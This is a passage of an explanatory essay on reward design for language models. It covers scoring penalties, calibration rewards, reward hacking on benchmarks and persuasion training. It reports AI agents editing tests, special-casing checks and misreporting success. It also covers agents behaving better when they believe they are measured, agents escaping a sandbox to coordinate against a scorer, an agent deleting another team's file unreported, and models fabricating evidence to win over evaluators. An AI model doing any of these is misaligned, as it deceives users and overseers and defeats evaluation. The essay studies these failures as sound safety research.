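The obvious repair is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

Suppose that developers want the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*. Then answering should earn exactly 0, the same as "I don't know", when *p* = *t*. Setting *t* − (1 − *t*)*k* to zero gives

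*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for a threshold of 0.75, and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0.75, a model with a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average if it answered, so it does better to abstain.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
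|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that reached 700 points by guessing drops to about −200, while the one that answered "I don't know" when unsure still has 600.

Examiners have long used such penalties, including on India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks that AI developers already compete on and stating the confidence threshold in every question. A single model can then do best at every threshold by comparing its confidence with the number given. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking depends on whether a model happens to be about as cautious as the people who wrote the test.

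The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which is much greater for a wrong drug dose than for a wrong quiz answer, but Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work this out for every use. Unless the grader distinguishes between degrees of error, the scheme also counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

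A penalty also helps only if the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 85 percent of the time but can't distinguish them. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it averages 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 points per question, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores 0. Strict penalties can therefore push such a model towards refusing to answer.

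### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to be both correct and calibrated. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

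reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard way to mark probability forecasts. A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward works out to

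*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. The average reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also does best by giving that answer. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average by saying so and loses 0.4 on average by claiming certainty. It doesn't need a separate "I don't know" option, because a guess with a confidence near zero earns or loses almost nothing.

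If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state zero confidence and receive a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues point out this danger in earlier methods. Adding a reward for correctness removes the danger when confidence is graded with the Brier score, but not with every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common rule for forecasts, an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right and is reported with 50 percent confidence earns about −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns more, at 0.

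Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often couldn't be sure. They trained one copy with a reward for correctness alone and another with the combined reward. To measure *calibration error*, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group.

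| Version of the model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63 percent of the time and always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error of 0.37, and the model with the correctness reward apparently behaved much like this. Its calibration improved on HotpotQA, probably because more of its overconfident answers were now correct, but got worse on other datasets. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a similar experiment on maths problems, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

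Asking for more careful thought reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

The calibration error was still 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training a second model to predict whether the first was right. This did fairly well, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. The combined reward did better and doesn't require running two models, but much of the benefit seems to come from scoring confidence at all.

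### Right answers from bad reasoning

An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final result, so it gives the same credit to every route to the right answer. Suppose a model attempts a four-option multiple-choice question 100 times. In 40 attempts it reasons correctly and gets the right answer. In the other 60 its reasoning is faulty and leads to one of the options more or less at random, so about 15 of these are right too. Training then strengthens about 55 attempts, more than a quarter of which contain faulty reasoning.

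Over many questions the sound method still becomes more common, because it earns a reward every time and the faulty one earns it a quarter of the time. But training selects against faulty reasoning only to the extent that it produces wrong answers. For example, the rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four leaves out the exceptions for century years, yet it is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. If all the training questions come from that period, a model with this short rule scores exactly as well as a model with the full one, even though it would wrongly call 2100 a leap year. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between correct reasoning and the score is zero, so selection does not favor correct reasoning.

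A calibration reward doesn't solve this, because a model with the short rule would answer every training question correctly, so its high confidence would be accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, as well as in its answer, which may help it detect a weak argument. But this still relies on the model's own estimate, and if the rule never failed in training, little would have lowered that estimate. Finding the error takes either a test question from outside the usual range or an evaluator who reads the steps.

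### Exploiting the checker

Everything so far assumes that the checker marks answers correctly. When it doesn't, a program can pass without solving the problem, as GenProg's evolved programs did by returning empty lists and deleting files. Today's agents have many more ways to exploit a faulty checker because they can write and run code, search the web and open files.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that squares a number and tests it with 3 and 5. An agent can write one that returns 9 for 3, 25 for 5 and nothing sensible for any other input. Programmers call this *special-casing* the tests. The agent can also edit the test file so that any output passes, or find where the expected outputs are stored and copy them. All three methods earn the full reward if it depends only on whether the tests pass.

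Independent evaluators were reporting such behaviour by 2025. At the end of that year NIST, the US standards agency, published a study of cheating on agent evaluations that included several cases others had found. The evaluator METR had seen models change tests or scoring code, and obtain the reference answer used to check their work. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers with a search tool. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug fixing, agents had searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code.

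It can be hard to tell an exploit from an unusual but legitimate solution. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic avoided this problem with ImpossibleBench, a set of impossible versions of common benchmarks. For example, if a test contradicts the written instructions, an agent can pass only by cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. Because the tasks can't be solved honestly, these rates reflect how models behave when they are stuck more than how often they cheat on ordinary work.

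NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the intent of the people who designed the evaluation, even if no rule forbade it and the model had no way of knowing their intent. This makes sense for judging whether a benchmark measures skill, since an agent that finds the answer online hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. But a cheating rate defined this way doesn't measure dishonesty, because an agent with a search engine and no instructions about using it may reasonably assume that it's allowed to use a published solution.

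Some checkers are easy to exploit because their designers keep making the same mistakes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, like any software that somebody might attack.

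Another approach is to leave the opportunity to cheat in place and try to detect the agents that take it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily special-case or edit the tests. They compared three detectors: extra tests that the agent couldn't see, a language model that judged the solution, and a check for changes to the test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved on it only slightly, even though they should be good at exposing special-casing because an agent can't prepare for inputs it has never seen.

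### From exploit to habit

If a model exploits a loophole in a test, its score is wrong. If it does this during training, the reward also makes it more likely to exploit the loophole again. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines this in four training environments with different loopholes. None of the models was told to use them.

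- In one environment, whether the model had to follow the rules depended on the context. Models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.
- Another scored answers with an automatic metric that stood in for quality. Models learned to copy text that raised it.
- A third left the score itself within the model's reach, in a field that it could edit. Models learned to change it.
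- In the last one the model assessed its own work. Models learned to claim that their answers were correct when they weren't.

The environment with self-assessment shows why a calibration reward needs an independent answer key. If the model also decides whether its answer was right, it can express confidence every time, mark every answer correct, and never lose a point.

Models often found these exploits, and their scores on the actual task sometimes stayed the same or even rose while they did. A developer who watched only the usual performance figures could miss the problem entirely. The exploits transferred to other tasks in structured but limited ways. They also passed from one model to another when a second model learned from the first one's outputs, and in several cases they were harder to remove if a model had learned them through its own rewards. (Learning to cheat can also lead to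 broader misbehaviour, which is a separate question.)

Models don't always learn to exploit their rewards, though. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit to watch reward hacking emerge. Getting models to hack through RL was harder than it expected. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalised much more readily.

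Training might fail to produce an exploit because a reward can strengthen only what a model does. If a model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem, the exploit appears in fewer than 2 percent of the problems. A habit that carries over from one problem to the next gets many more chances to earn a reward. So the same loophole may be harmless for one family of models and not for another, and a developer can't tell whether it is harmful by examining the loophole alone.

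Cheating can spread even when nobody updates a model's weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

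The shared record works like a selection loop in which agents produce solutions, the tests accept some of them, and other agents copy what they see. But most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record.

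Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see only its neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The rate of spontaneous cheating was much lower than the 33 percent in the first experiment, so it depends on the set-up. Seeing another agent cheat had a large effect in both experiments.

### How often agents cheat

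Published rates of reward hacking range from almost zero to more than a third. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tool-use tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored near the task. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek-R1 model.

Cybersecurity tasks have produced much higher rates of cheating. In many of them, an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the *flag*, to prove it got in. The checker compares only the flag, so an agent that finds it somewhere else gets full marks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 such tasks for the security company Dreadnode and had every run audited. When not instructed against cheating, agents cheated in 37.1 percent of their successful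 runs. They searched the web for published solutions and read flag files from the evaluation's infrastructure. Counting the runs with cheating as failures lowers the average success rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent.

Earlier audits had made the problem look minor. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In the Dreadnode study, cheated successes made up about 15 percent of all runs. Differences in the choice of models, access to the web and the definition of cheating may all have contributed to the gap.

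Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest version of the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Overall, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still had successes that involved cheating, and four cheated more under some of the prompts than without them. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to probing the infrastructure. Much of the original cheating therefore seems to have come from agents doing things that nobody had forbidden, but the remaining 8.5 percent occurred even though they had been told not to cheat.

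In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Sessions from ordinary work give a better idea of what users encounter. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2 percent of them, an agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. At that rate, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once a week.

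Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them "reward hacking" and 45 "test tampering". Nobody has verified the reports, and people tend to post when something has gone wrong, so the collection gives examples of what can happen but can't show how often it does.

### The newest models

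On December 1, 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of leading models. Its reward hacking test runs 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

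| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, so rates also vary within a company. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of cheating a great deal, and the gap between the best and worst models has become large. Some of the most capable models now have the lowest rates, so ImpossibleBench's finding that more capable models generally cheat more no longer describes the field well.

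Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In one of its scenarios, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The goal included leaving other people's work alone, but a simple measurement of free space wouldn't show whether the agent had done so.

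With so few repeats, the rates are quite uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order of the best models means little. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide large differences between them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get a rate of 4 percent, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

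Other tests of the same models have given higher rates. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested several models on a benchmark of *honeypots*, environments that contain a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although the two had tied at 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two of the environments.

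peralice then took an environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If a model cheats less when it believes that someone is measuring its behaviour, a low rate on a benchmark may overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. That would be Ofria's problem again, with a model that can read the prompt in place of short programs that responded to particular inputs. But the experiment used a single environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

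Cheating outside a controlled test can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. GPT-6.2 Astra was released four months later, and its 0.8 percent was measured on much more ordinary tasks.

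Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations sounded so reasonable that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, and the difference affected what the solutions did.

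## Rewarding persuasion of the evaluator

When an evaluator relies on a model's explanations, explanations as plausible as Fable 5.2's raise the model's score. On a task without an answer key, the evaluator may have little else to rely on. Some tasks, such as negotiating a price or selling a house, consist of changing someone's mind. The metric is then what the evaluator believes, but the goal is usually for those beliefs to be true.

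Suppose a model plays the prosecutor in a trial and receives a reward equal to the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt. The juror starts at 10 percent. The case file contains one good witness, whose testimony is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. By Bayes' rule, this testimony raises the estimate to 50 percent, which earns the model 0.4. If the model then invents a second, equally convincing witness, the estimate rises to 90 percent and the reward doubles to 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on whether the witnesses exist, so a model that keeps inventing them can earn more than the evidence in the file would allow.

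A juror who expected the prosecutor to invent evidence would discount it. In the economic theory of *Bayesian persuasion*, the listener knows how the speaker chooses what to reveal and updates correctly. If one defendant in ten is guilty, such a juror's final estimates of the probability of guilt must average 10 percent over many trials. The prosecutor can still win more convictions by choosing what to reveal, but can't raise that average. So if training the prosecutor does raise it, either the juror's starting estimate was wrong for those cases or the juror trusts the prosecutor too much.

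*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to train a language model with 3 billion parameters to change a second model's opinions. The reward grew as the second model's stated position moved in the desired direction. The trained model became about as persuasive as much larger models. The theory assumes a speaker who selects among true facts, but a language model that writes free text can also make facts up.

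### The Old Bailey game

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model makes up when its reward depends on persuasion. They used records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence is much easier to identify than in an open-ended argument. They trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

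The model being trained plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. A second model plays the juror and sees only the case background and the prosecutor's arguments. The prosecutor argues for three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability of guilt. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. A "neutral" juror starts at 50 percent and a "stubborn" one at 10 percent.

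The prosecutors were two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror's belief started at 0.1, so the shift could not have exceeded 0.9. Over the same steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

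In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its argument to the juror, the trained 4-billion-parameter model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because no trial in the collection is later than 1913.

The prosecutor's instructions said "Be honest about what you present," but training evidently overrode them, since the reward didn't depend on honesty. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed would be true. This made the juror unusually easy to deceive, and a person might have found the video absurd. But the juror could probably have caught many of the fabrications if it had seen the evidence list, since Wei and colleagues used the same model, with the list, to count them.

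By the end of training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained some false information, compared with 73 percent of games with the neutral one. The example of the invented witness suggests why. A juror who starts at 50 percent needs one witness of that strength to reach 90 percent, while a juror who starts at 10 percent needs two. A more sceptical evaluator needs more evidence, and if the evaluator can't check it, the model may make up the rest.

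The behavior carried over to two tasks outside the training. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that give more energy. The trained models made substantially more false claims in both, and the larger model more than doubled its count. A 14-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained on the trials showed a similar pattern. They haven't tested models as large as those leading companies release, or human jurors.

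### Honest arguments paid too

Wei and colleagues also sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classified 11 of them as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing or misquoting evidence. Others put illegitimate pressure on the juror, for example by dictating what probability to report or speaking as if on the court's behalf. The other 31 include logical argument and storytelling, but also time pressure and creating a sense of scarcity, so the classification is fairly lenient.

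To find out which strategies the reward favoured, they collected 8,800 games under various instructions, some of which told the model to use just one strategy. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some versions of the prosecutor are more persuasive overall, so they subtracted the average effect of each case and each version before measuring the correlation between each strategy and the juror's final belief.

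Misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and false information were among the strategies that correlated most strongly with a higher score. Logical argument also correlated positively, as did *anchoring*, which means giving the listener an early reference point. In terms of the Price equation, honest and dishonest strategies both had a positive covariance with the score. The reward favored any strategy that worked, honest or not, and training then strengthened whichever ones were easiest for the model to discover. These correlations can't show that a given strategy caused the juror to change its mind, since strategies often appear together.

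### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim *deception* if the model recognises that it is false, and *hallucination* if it does not. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training, and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. Sometimes they asked directly and provided the evidence list. At other times they replayed the game to just before the claim and had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor was required to answer truthfully.

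The invented claims became more blatant as training went on, in that any given model found the later ones easier to recognise. But the models got worse at recognising them. When shown the same set of claims, a model from later in training accepted more of them as true. Models also made more mistakes while playing the game than when asked directly.

Some of the fabrication therefore seems to happen because the model doesn't notice that it is making things up. The answers given during the game are harder to interpret, because a model trained to persuade the juror may vouch for a claim for the same reason it made the claim. This objection applies less to the direct question. Either way, a lie and an honest mistake get the same reward if the juror believes them, so the reward does nothing to preserve the model's ability to tell them apart.

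### Reducing fabrication

The simplest remedy was to tell the model which strategies were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this instruction reduced the number of different misaligned strategies per game by 6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14 percent for the larger one. First training the models on examples of clean arguments reduced the number further, by as much as 45 percent for the smaller model when the examples came from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the benefit faded once the models were rewarded for persuasion. In some games, the model used strategies in its argument that its private reasoning had identified as forbidden.

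Another remedy subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a different model detects in the game. This worked much better, though the models didn't become as persuasive as they had without the penalty.

| Training with the penalty | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B | Change in misaligned strategies, 8B | Change in belief shift, 4B | Change in belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
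| No examples first | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples first | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

When only belief shift counted, it had grown by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one. Those runs used simpler instructions, so the comparison is rough. The best combination gave a trade-off between persuasion and misalignment similar to that of the far more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

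The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts, possibly because it counts strategies rather than individual claims. Any false information in a game incurs a penalty of 0.3, and further false claims in that game add nothing to it. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, though Wei and colleagues don't report trying it.

Using the same model to impose the penalty and to measure whether it worked is also risky, because training might produce violations that this model fails to detect. Human reviewers checked its verdicts on 30 games, including some by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts. That is reassuring, although reviewers who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it.

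Finally, Wei and colleagues trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence while still rewarding them for persuasion. The models became almost perfect at recognising it but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Conversely, the penalty reduced those strategies without making the models much better at recognising fabrications. So even if a model fabricates evidence partly because it fails to notice, teaching it to notice isn't enough as long as fabrication is rewarded.

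### Human evaluators who accept wrong answers

Concern about this kind of reward goes back to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots using a reward model based on people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes, with the story available, to decide which choice was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For the story task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of this task and one on general preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded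 passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval went up, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't getting lazier. Both models made up evidence about the stories, but the trained model's evidence was more believable and its arguments were more consistent. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled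 people far less often when they were wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code for this experiment and found serious bugs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that these bugs may account for much of the result. During training, the stories were cut so short that about 87 percent of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't reward the language model for answering correctly, and it couldn't learn to do so.

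Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They had the computing budget to rerun only this setting and didn't repeat the human part of the study. The programming problems are a less extreme case, though about a third of their descriptions had also been cut short.

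The story results are thus a good example of what persuasion training does when the evaluator can't check anything, because the reward then covaries with a convincing style but not with correctness. They are poor evidence about ordinary training, in which graders usually see enough to catch some mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback can reward misleading people, and say that user feedback has done so in real products.

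### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion with real people on a much larger scale. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move the participant towards a position, and the participant rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A language model then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

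In one part of the study, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive, regardless of accuracy. For the open-weight models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Changing the instructions could add about as much persuasion, but it reduced accuracy much more. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. With these instructions, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate.

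Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate. The averages in the study were 5.6 claims and 16 percent. The combination would therefore make about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of information, and that models make more mistakes when asked for more of it.

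If so, staying accurate may reduce persuasiveness less here than in the Old Bailey game, where the prosecutor had limited true evidence. A model arguing about housing policy can draw on much more. A different kind of training, on examples of earlier persuasive conversations, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. Selecting for persuasion alone still won't favour the more accurate model, because it doesn't penalise mistakes that no one notices.

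### Models against paid persuaders

A persuasion reward favours honesty only to the extent that people are easier to convince of true claims than false ones. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference with a quiz of ten two-option questions. Participants earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for each successful attempt. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

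| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but its lead was three times as large when it argued for wrong ones. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did better than humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

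People followed Claude almost twice as often when it was right, but this overstates the advantage of telling the truth, because most people would have picked the right answer anyway. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Honest persuasion by Claude raised this by 12.2 percentage points, and dishonest persuasion lowered it by 15.1. A reward for changing people's minds, like the one in the Old Bailey game, would therefore have been about equal for honest and dishonest persuasion.

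Participants learned from experience. Claude's lead over humans started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mostly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Participants who were confident of the right answer when Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time afterwards, instead of 72.6 percent. People can evidently correct for an unreliable persuader, but they need to know enough about some of the questions to notice when it is wrong.

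Part of Claude's advantage may come from confident wording. Claude used words like "completely" and "totally" more often than people did, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. Liu and colleagues are cautious about this finding because they only counted the words and didn't check how each was used.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that arguing for the truth gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. Truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when people were unsure of the answer. Falsehood was less persuasive only to the minority who were already confident of the truth. Of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence, 45 percent were wrong. The advantage of truth may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

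### Two opposed persuaders

If a model can mislead its evaluator, a second model might be rewarded for exposing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, so each copy gets more reward by finding flaws in the other's case.

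Suppose a debater defending a wrong answer wins 40 percent of the time with honest arguments. An invented fact raises this to 70 percent if it goes unchallenged but lowers it to 10 percent if the opponent exposes it. Inventing facts therefore raises the debater's overall win rate only if the opponent exposes fewer than half of them. For a lone persuader, inventing a fact always improves its chances because there is no opponent to expose it.

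Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They treat the claim as an empirical question, since it could be true for some topics and false for others.

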